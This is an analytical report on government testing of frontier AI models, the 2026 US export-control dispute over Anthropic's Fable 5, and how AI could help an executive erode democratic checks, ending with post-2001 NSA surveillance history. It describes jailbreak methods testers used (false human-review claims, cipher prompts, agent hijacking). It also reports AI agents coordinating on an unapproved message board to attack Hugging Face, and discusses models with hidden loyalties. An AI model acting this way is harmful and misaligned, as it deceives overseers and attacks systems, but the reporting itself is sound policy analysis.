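A developer can't always tell how dangerous its own model is. Whether an answer about nuclear weapons would help someone build one depends on facts that governments keep secret. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that this secrecy makes the risk hard to evaluate "for a private company acting alone". Governments also know which hacking methods foreign intelligence services use and what past biological weapons programmes tried, so officials who test a model may find dangers that the company's own tests miss.

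### How the testing works

Much of this testing takes place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and at the UK AI Security Institute. Both began as "AI safety institutes" and changed their names in 2025. Developers take part voluntarily, and neither office has the legal power to stop a release.

Testers start by measuring what the model can do. They might give it a simulated company network to break into, or ask it to fix a failed laboratory procedure and have biologists grade the answer. They prefer a version without the usual refusals, because a model that declines to answer can look less capable than it is. They then test the version meant for the public for jailbreaks, which are ways to get the model to do what its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of dangerous requests.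 After the company changes its safeguards, the testers try again.

In 2025 both offices tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which feeds an agent false instructions, and could then take over the user's session about half the time, even though OpenAI's other protections had seemed to make the flaws harmless. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute, which focused on biological misuse, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

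Both offices had access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers got past early classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request, and by writing harmful questions in cipher. One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign its safeguards rather than patch them.

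These are real improvements, though the developers chose which findings to describe. Little in those findings seems to have required classified knowledge. They show that skilled attackers with good access are valuable, but a company could also hire such attackers itself.

### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are a better test of what only a government can contribute. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Claude would reveal dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

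After a year of tests, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates such conversations from harmless ones on topics such as reactors or medicine. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says that the developers tested it on more than 300 invented prompts to avoid using customers' private conversations. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly.

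The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic has since deployed it on real Claude traffic and says early results look good.

The test was too small to show how the classifier would perform across millions of conversations. Even if 300 of the prompts had been harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a hundred would have had about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. The 5.2 percent it missed also matters, because a determined user can rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, about one in twenty would succeed, although the blocked attempts might alert the company.

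Still, Anthropic could hardly have written the list of warning signs by itself. The NNSA's knowledge now helps protect a product the public uses, and the agency did not need to use Claude in its own operations to contribute that knowledge.

### The June 2026 order

In spring 2026, UK testers found that Mythos Preview could carry out long simulated cyberattacks. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government a larger role in judging such models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a "voluntary framework". Under this framework, developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

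The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also said it was not overseeing AI models, because that would be government overreach, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The test does not measure whether a model could help with biological or nuclear weapons, or whether it is misaligned. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking ability, but it is also a hacking agency that wants to use these models. If a model can find zero-days, the NSA could use thirty days of early access for its own hacking as well as for testing. The order leaves the limits on use to the framework. Axios reports that the framework requires secure storage and detailed logs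 of who opens a model, which would help, but the public cannot read its terms.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected cyberdefenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

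Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive took the matter to senior officials. On June 12, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

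Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so the export rule led it to switch both models off for everyone. A US official told Axios, in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that Amodei called Lutnick to say the letter would take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The government argues that it had to act fast. A trusted company had reported that the safeguards on a very capable hacking model could fail, and the model was already public. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. One official called export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nolan cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same jailbreak,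 though the evidence was unclear. If the officials were right, waiting for a full investigation could have done far more harm than a few weeks without Fable.

Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said that the danger was slight. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable took almost nothing away from attackers. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

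Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios says CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes as not good enough. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still fall short of what officials want. CAISI could have helped the public judge these accounts, but its own is missing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the office to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order.

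Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos was still available only to selected organisations.

More testing before launch might not have prevented the dispute, because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is now drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first two.

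### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that the government had asked for the limit and knew who the companies were. It complied but objected, in a post quoted by *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a general release on July 8.

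Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and declined to publish it. According to Axios, it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, although nobody can recall those after release. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

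Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, sued for the documents. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official as saying in August that unclassified material need not be "broadcast" to everyone. In October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that these include the seven-page framework itself. It also reports that one of the grounds was Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified information, so either the official was wrong or someone has since classified at least part of the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

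### Is this licensing without law?

Critics on the left and right say the government has in effect created a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that after June 12 no developer could treat a government request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Just Security had argued that a mandatory permit system would need a statutory basis, which the executive order did not provide.

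The Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as authority for its letter to Anthropic, along with a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this use of export law was new because people use Fable over the internet without receiving a copy, and the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, but the controls ended within weeks through negotiation.

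"De facto licensing" is a fair description of June and July 2026, when two leading developers needed the government's approval before the public could use their best models. Some critics are not against such a power, but they object to an executive that writes the rules in secret and applies them without a clear route to appeal. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic wants a law that grants such a power, with a transparent process.

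The Center for American Progress warns that under such rules, a president could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. There is also no proof that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic led to the withdrawal, and Sacks denied that it did. The limits on OpenAI suggest that officials had wider concerns. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a punishment. This is a problem for premise 5, because the executive gained control over the release of frontier AI faster than Congress or the courts could respond.

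Control can also make testing less useful. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the June letter could discourage companies from being open with the government. A developer that reports a weakness may lose its product for three weeks. But the government needs some power to act on what it finds, because a test that can never delay a release is only advice. Clear thresholds would reduce developers' fear of reporting weaknesses without removing that power. The government also needs enough people who can judge the results. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said that officials had not hired the necessary experts and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system".

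### Does testing require military supply?

Some testing doesn't require government involvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's complaint summarises the findings that METR and Redwood published on August 26. From about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unapproved message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI released its own 37-page report the same day. The public therefore had a detailed explanation within about six weeks, but it still has no official account of what CAISI found in Fable.

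METR's independence is limited because it investigated at OpenAI's invitation. It also has no classified nuclear information to check a model's answers against. Independent evaluators are well placed to study misalignment, METR's main concern, and to publish their findings. Governments are still needed for their knowledge of weapons, and they could insist on access more effectively than a nonprofit if a law gave them that right.

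Neither kind of testing requires a developer to equip soldiers or spies. The NNSA needed a secure copy of Claude, a small group of experts and time, and it gave its findings to Anthropic to improve the public product. Anthropic can't see the prompts on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it learns little from that use about how its model fails. Testers also need things that operational users don't, such as early versions, models without refusals and details of how the safeguards work.

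Supporters of equipping governments can reply that officials learn most about a model by using it. This is partly true, since intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their classified systems and discovered how exposed those systems were. But that was a defensive exercise, which a narrower contract would still allow.

Events in 2026 also showed that a government can test a company's models without buying them for its military. Although the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic, other parts of the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before its June launch. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power.

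## How an elected executive could use AI against domestic checks

An election decides who runs the army, the police and the tax office, but it does little to limit how the winner uses them before the next election. Those limits come from domestic checks, so Premise 5, that democratic governments will use frontier AI within limits, depends on how strong the checks are now and whether they would still work once the executive had the AI.

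### Backsliding and self-coups

Sitting leaders can end a democracy slowly or, through a self-coup, quickly. In July 2021 President Kais Saïed of Tunisia suspended parliament, and the army blocked its gates. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but enough legislators got inside to vote it down within hours.

The slow way to escape domestic checks is democratic backsliding. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), calls its most common modern form "executive aggrandisement", in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the executive one at a time, usually through legal channels such as new laws, court appointments or referendums. Each change makes it harder for opponents to challenge the next. Bermeo's examples include Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who kept winning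 elections while he did this.

Executive aggrandisement is harder to resist than a coup because it has no obvious moment of crisis. A soldier sent to clear a parliament knows he is taking part in a coup, but a clerk who applies a new rule on charity funding may not realise he is helping the executive gain power.

### How healthy are the democracies?

The best-known measure of democratic decline comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that combines the judgments of more than 4,200 country experts. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries where democracy was declining at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and only 13 still are. Eight of the 13 joined the list in the past two years, so it is too early to say whether they will remain democracies.

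V-Dem calls a country an electoral democracy if it has free and fair elections and the freedoms that go with them. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that can restrain the executive, which is the part that matters most for premise 5. The project's Liberal Democracy Index combines both parts on a scale from 0 to 1. The United States and some of its allies stood as follows at the end of 2025:

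| Country | V-Dem category | Index score | In decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Liberal (borderline) | 0.80 | No |
| Germany | Liberal | 0.78 | No |
| Canada | Electoral (borderline) | 0.74 | No |
| South Korea | Liberal | 0.74 | No |
| Japan | Liberal | 0.73 | No |
| United Kingdom | Electoral (borderline) | 0.69 | Yes |
| Italy | Liberal (borderline) | 0.64 | Yes |
| United States | Electoral (borderline) | 0.57 | Yes |
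| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 0.32 | Yes |

V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, the country's largest drop in data going back to 1789. The score for how well Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 election figures still reflect the 2024 vote. Britain's decline is mostly in freedom of expression and the media, so it is weaker evidence about whether Parliament could stop a prime minister.

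Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators published a dissent in the same report. They stand by the data but consider some conclusions about global decline overstated. In 175 of 179 countries, the index did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. They also call the borders between categories arbitrary. The table supports this, since it classes Japan as a liberal democracy but not Canada, which scores slightly higher. But they agree with the report about the United States, whose fall they call "the big story".

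Other critics distrust expert scoring altogether, because experts may share a political outlook or react to alarming headlines. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global backsliding. Such measures are harder to bias, but they can miss a legislature that no longer questions the executive. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* accuses Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly surveys American political scientists, of bias.

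In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 political scientists gave American democracy an average of 60 out of 100 in July, up from a low of 53 in April 2025. They had recently given Britain 83 and Canada 88. Bright Line Watch adjusts some of its experts' forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. Partisan bias can't easily explain the American rating, though, since Republican voters gave their own country 59. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that three separate indices, including V-Dem's, showed American democracy weakening over the past decade.

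In the same survey, only 3 percent of the experts described the United States as having free elections and strong checks on those in power. Fifty-five percent chose free elections with moderate checks, and 41 percent chose tilted elections with weak checks. The experts may be too gloomy, but few of them see the strong checks that premise 5 needs.

### Why it matters that people can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can resign, leak, work slowly or refuse. In 1972 an aide to President Richard Nixon gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the federal tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. In South Korea, the Constitutional Court found that legislators had been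 able to vote quickly to lift martial law in 2024 partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Refusal by officials can be a strong check even if most of them obey, as most have in most dictatorships. Suppose a president wants audits of 20,000 opponents, and each audit takes 40 hours. The audits would take 800,000 hours, or a year's work for about 440 officials. If each official has an independent 1 percent chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is about 99 percent. If AI does the audits and five people supervise it, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

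Officials do not decide independently of one another, and fear can keep a whole office from objecting. But AI agents are much less independent than people. Given the same instructions, 440 copies of one model will tend to make the same choice. Replacing officials with AI could therefore strengthen the check that human staff provide if the model is trained to refuse unlawful orders, or remove it entirely if the model is trained to obey. The people who train the model and those who accept it for use decide which kind is deployed.

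In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, published on Windows on Theory, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity also uses the tax agency as an example. The researcher imagines an AI-staffed IRS whose leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Even a well-behaved AI agent might not know that someone had picked its case for political reasons, because it may see only the case file. A human auditor, by contrast, reads the news and can work out what is going on.

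The researcher thinks this would not require robots or a model as clever as a Nobel laureate, because the state already has the legal power and the police. If so, the danger at home could arrive before the "country of geniuses" on which the developers' case for a military lead depends. The researcher also thinks current models are capable, or nearly capable, of automating much of the agency's work, but a real tax agency would still have to connect them to old databases and let them act without a person's signature.

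AI would also reduce what an executive loses in a purge. An executive that drives out disloyal officials usually loses their skills too, which limits what it can do next. Nord and colleagues report that President Trump fired independent inspectors general, who look for abuses inside government, across at least 17 agencies. They also cite an estimate that more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025. Many left because of cuts rather than a test of loyalty, but an executive with capable AI would not have to hire people to replace them.

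American leaders have also quarrelled openly over whether the military should refuse unlawful orders. According to Nord and colleagues, the White House accused Democratic lawmakers in 2025 of seditious behaviour "punishable by death". Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that the lawmakers were accused because they had said it should.

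### Forethought's three routes to power

The fullest study of the problem is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and they describe three ways AI would make this easier.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. Heads of government or military commanders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law or the institution. A coup would then need no human supporters. This is the most direct threat from an elected executive, because a president can order the replacement openly and cite good reasons, such as lower costs or faster decisions in war.

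The second threat is hidden loyalty. Someone who controls a model's development could make it serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone, and the model might still pass its security tests. The leaders of an AI company are better placed to do this than a president is, though a president could pressure them. Hidden loyalty would defeat checks that depend on inspection, since auditors might honestly tell a legislature that nothing was wrong. No leader is known to have done this, so the threat is more speculative than the first.

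The third is exclusive access to advanced capabilities. A few officials might be the only people with the best AI for strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and could use it to gain power step by step. The danger depends on the gap in capabilities between the executive and everyone who might oppose it. A court whose clerks have last year's model would be at a disadvantage against a justice department with this year's. The unpublished framework that gives the US government early access to new models could widen that gap, although 30 days of early access is a short lead.

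Davidson also considers a less sudden danger, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The summary of his interview in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) calls this "autocratisation" and lists it separately from military coups and from private groups that build their own armed forces. It is a form of Bermeo's executive aggrandisement that involves fewer people.

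Forethought's strongest claims are about AI that can replace people almost completely, including in the armed forces. The models of 2026 can't do that, but they can do a growing share of office work, so an executive could use them for backsliding sooner than for a coup.

### A hypothetical president

A hypothetical president has won a fair election, and her party controls the legislature. She has AI agents that do office work about as well as a competent official, but no robot soldiers. She wants to stay in power and prefers to look law-abiding.

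1. **Staffing.** The president replaces most tax and licensing inspectors with AI agents to save money. The legislature approves, and the change is lawful and popular. No check has failed yet, but there are now few inspectors left who could refuse an order.

2. **Investigation.** An aide gives the agents new criteria for choosing whom to audit. The criteria never mention politics, but they pick out the opposition's donors, several newspapers and the charities that sue the government. Many of the targets have made real mistakes in their accounts, as most large organisations do. **Refusal by officials fails**, because each agent sees an ordinary file and only the aide's small team knows the purpose.

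3. **Legal work.** The targets go to court. Government models draft replies to thousands of lawsuits at almost no cost, appeal every loss and rewrite each blocked order under a different law. The judges remain honest and often rule against the president, but a newspaper may go bankrupt before it wins. **The courts fail** through delay, without anyone disobeying them.

4. **Oversight.** A few legislators ask who chose the targets. The executive replies that software did, and that the instructions are secret because criminals could exploit them. **The legislature and the press fail**, since the majority will not force the release of the records and no former inspector comes forward to explain them.

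5. **Enforcement.** People protest. AI matches faces in the crowd to names, and agents send out fines, suspend professional licences and freeze bank accounts. The president needs only a small, loyal police unit for the arrests. **Refusal by the police fails**, because most of the punishment no longer passes through their hands.

6. **The election.** Officials count the votes honestly, but the opposition has lost donors, newspapers and some of its candidates. **The election is weakened but has not failed**, and the president could still lose.

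An executive who loses an election and tries to stay in office needs soldiers, and human soldiers may refuse, as some partly did in Seoul during the 2024 martial law attempt. Amodei has warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to. With such an army, a slow decline in democratic checks could end in a successful self-coup.

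The example shows how the steps could fit together without estimating how likely they are. It also assumes that the engineers who run the agents stay quiet. Computer logs could give an investigator better evidence than anyone had against Nixon's aides, if a court or a new legislature could obtain them. The legislature's decision at step 4 therefore matters most. A majority willing to investigate could stop the scheme there, so the fall in the score for Congress is more worrying than the smaller fall for the courts.

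Most of the scheme requires no contract with the military, so a developer that refused to supply the Pentagon but sold freely to tax and police agencies would have prevented very little of it. Supplying military and intelligence agencies adds two dangers. It brings more secrecy, which makes abuse harder to discover, and it allows armed force to be used with fewer people. The Windows on Theory researcher was glad that OpenAI's Pentagon deal excluded the department's intelligence agencies for the time being and did not cover the FBI or immigration enforcement. Those exclusions do more to protect Americans at home than a general statement that the customer is a democracy.

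### The objection that developers simply trust their customers

Critics say developers assume that the states they supply are trustworthy. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It says that "autocratic" describes how a state treats its own people and does not show that it threatens others. It argues that suppliers should judge a country by whether it is aggressive, and that by this test the United States, given its record of invasions and overthrown governments, is less trustworthy than China.

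That comparison is one-sided, because the article lists many American wars but doesn't mention Taiwan. Its basic point is sound, though, because holding elections does not stop a country from starting wars.

How a state is governed affects the risk of abuse at home, but here too the word "democracy" is a poor guide. Among the countries that V-Dem classes as democracies, scores range from 0.31 for Nigeria to 0.88 for Denmark. A supplier would need to know whether a country's legislature can still investigate its executive. Forethought makes this version of the objection more carefully than Current Affairs does, because it counts heads of state among the people who might stage a coup and doesn't assume that established democracies are safe.

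The objection applies to *Machines of Loving Grace* and *2028*, but not to Amodei's 2026 essays, in which he calls for limits on democratic governments. It also applies to Anthropic's conduct, since the company was supplying the government before he proposed those limits.

### Courts and elections still work

The strongest reply to these fears is the American midterm election of November 2026. McFaul (2026) writes in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* that the Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and that Trump's "autocratic project is now winding down". Frances Lee, a political scientist who had predicted a normal midterm, says in *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026) that turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century and that redrawn districts failed to protect the party in power. Other political scientists gave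 similar assessments to Langfitt (2026) in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*.

Courts have also restrained the executive. Nord and colleagues record that four federal judges ruled against Trump's orders targeting law firms that had represented his opponents. Judges also blocked many parts of an order that would have changed how states run elections. When the Justice Department asked nearly every state for voter records, 24 refused, and the department had to sue them.

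These restraints are evidence against the claim that American democracy had already failed. From January 2027 the new majorities will be able to hold hearings and demand documents, which the legislature in the hypothetical would not do. But the checks were under strain. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) describes a survey of federal judges, lawyers and law professors that found the rule of law at its weakest in at least a decade. In its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), Freedom House rated one area of American democracy stable between July and October, five under pressure and two of serious concern. After the vote, Okafor (2026), in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy*, still judged the country's democracy to be "in the red".

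The midterms also tested checks on the executive that depend on people. State officials decided whether to hand over voter records, and local officials counted the ballots. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026) reports that before the election the federal government had gathered voter data and run citizenship checks that made many errors. Better AI could make those citizenship checks more accurate, or let an executive challenge far more voters than local offices could defend. Americans could still vote against the president's party in 2026, but that is weaker evidence about a year when software does much of the work these officials did.

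### The developers' other replies

Developers can also answer that they discuss the danger themselves. Amodei has proposed legal limits, and the Windows on Theory researcher wants companies to measure threats to democracy as they already do for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company could usefully test, for example, whether its model would assist with selective prosecution when the request is split into small, harmless-looking tasks.

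So far the discussion has influenced developers' proposals less than one might expect. Amodei's June essay calls for mandatory testing of frontier models in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It doesn't call for testing whether they would help with an unlawful seizure of power, although it warns about that risk at length. There may be a good reason for the omission, because a government can't be relied on to test for its own abuses. A legislature or court would have to oversee that test.

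Another reply relies on premise 4, that a state without AI is weak. Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. If a government with nothing comparable could not defend its citizens, their rights at home would mean little.

The Windows on Theory researcher thinks Americans have more room for restraint than this suggests, because the United States has two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and a military budget larger than those of China and Russia combined. That argument applies less well to Taiwan or Estonia, and it would weaken if AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner expects. Either way, the need for defence is a reason to use military AI against foreign attackers, but not to let the executive use the same systems on its own citizens.

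### If governments go without, companies keep the power

Withholding AI from governments is also dangerous, because unelected companies would then control the strongest systems. Company leaders, as well as presidents, could use Forethought's second and third routes. Amodei accepts this point and compares today's developers with the East India Company, which came to rule much of India, and with the giant American firms of the late nineteenth century. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

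He proposes more separation of powers inside companies. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he wants the industry to go further. But voters have no say in such a trust, and they can't remove a chief executive as they can a president.

For now, companies are less dangerous than governments in one important way, because they can't arrest people, audit them or send troops into a city. A developer that wanted to rule a country would first have to capture the state or build a force that could defeat it. But the developer still has its frontier AI after the executive gets access, and the two may come to depend on each other, the company for contracts and the executive for models.

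The worry about companies is a good argument for public control of AI, but not for favouring the executive over courts, legislatures and auditors. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. Access at that price would let a congressional committee analyse a million pages of agency records, but the committee would still need the legal power to obtain them.

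## How technology companies cooperated with US surveillance after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American telephone companies, and later internet companies, gave the NSA access to their customers' communications. The government told them each time that the work was lawful. Like AI developers now, these companies gave intelligence agencies something the state could not easily get on its own. The aftermath is some of the best evidence on premise 5, because it happened in a democracy with working courts and a free press.

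### Stellar Wind

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to tap communications inside the United States for foreign intelligence. On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that court. The President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind, collected the content of international calls and emails when one party had a suspected link to terrorism. It also collected bulk metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Analysts started from a suspect's number, listed everyone who had been in contact with it, and then listed those people's contacts, which could take in 10,000 people if each person had 100 contacts.

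The NSA needed the companies because they owned the cables and switches. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (2009), a classified draft that later leaked, refers to them only by letters. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Companies A and B asked how they could help. B offered call records, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested that B contact the FBI. After Bush's order, the NSA went back to A and B and also approached C. Together the three could provide access to about 81 percent of calls into and out of the United States. All three agreed to help and started before the NSA's formal letters arrived.

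Company participation was voluntary. Over five years the NSA sent 147 letters asking companies for help, and nearly all of them cited the attorney general's approval. No law required the attorney general to sign Bush's orders, but Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel at the time, later told investigators for the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) that the cooperating companies needed to know the attorney general had approved. One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, had written the legal opinion behind that approval. The NSA's general counsel and its inspector general each asked to see the opinion, and the vice president's lawyer refused both requests.

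In March 2004 that approval ran out. New Justice Department lawyers had found that Yoo's opinion misdescribed parts of the programme. The opinion also ignored a section of the 1978 law that allows wiretaps without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declares war. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to renew the programme. Gonzales and the president's chief of staff then went to the hospital where the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, but he would not overrule Comey.

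Bush renewed the surveillance program anyway, with Gonzales signing in Ashcroft's place. The NSA's next letters to the companies disclosed the change, and the three main companies kept supplying the content of calls. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and within days Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata. The officials' refusal restrained the president only briefly, since in July the surveillance court signed an order that restored most of what the NSA had lost.

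### Room 641A and the companies that refused

According to Richelson and Blanton's *Electronic Surveillance From the Cold War to Al-Qaeda*, the public learned of the programme on December 16, 2005, when The New York Times reported it on its front page. The newspaper had held the story for about a year at the government's request.

A month later Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The documents described a device in AT&T's San Francisco building that split the light in its fibre-optic cables and sent a full copy of the internet traffic to a locked room, 641A. The equipment inside could sift traffic in bulk, and Klein said that only staff with NSA clearance could enter. The documents are good evidence that AT&T could copy both domestic and foreign traffic, but they do not show what the NSA kept.

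Some companies did not take part. According to the NSA draft, Company F asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the programme was legal, but stayed out because it feared lawsuits. Company G wanted to consult outside lawyers, so the NSA dropped the request rather than let more people know about the programme. The draft mentions no punishment for either company.

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a telephone company in Denver. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said in 2006 that he had turned down a request for customers' call records because the government had no warrant. At the time, he was facing 42 counts of insider trading over about $101 million of share sales. Nacchio argued that Qwest had lost secret government contracts after he rejected an NSA request in February 2001, months before the attacks, and that he had expected income from them when he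 sold his shares. The judge excluded most of his classified evidence, and in 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 of the counts.

Nobody has proved that the NSA retaliated. The verdict doesn't show whether it did, because the jury was deciding what Nacchio knew about Qwest's finances. His account of the refusal may also be too simple. In the NSA draft, Company E's chief executive agreed in February 2002 to help with security for the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but its general counsel later decided against helping. The draft does not identify Company E, but Qwest was a sponsor of those Games.

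### Congress changes the law

After the programme became public, one telephone company told the NSA that it would rather hand over call records under a court order than on the president's authority. The surveillance court issued the order in May 2006, and the NSA kept essentially the same access to bulk records. In January 2007 the court also began authorising the collection of content. It was stricter about content than about call records, and the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000.

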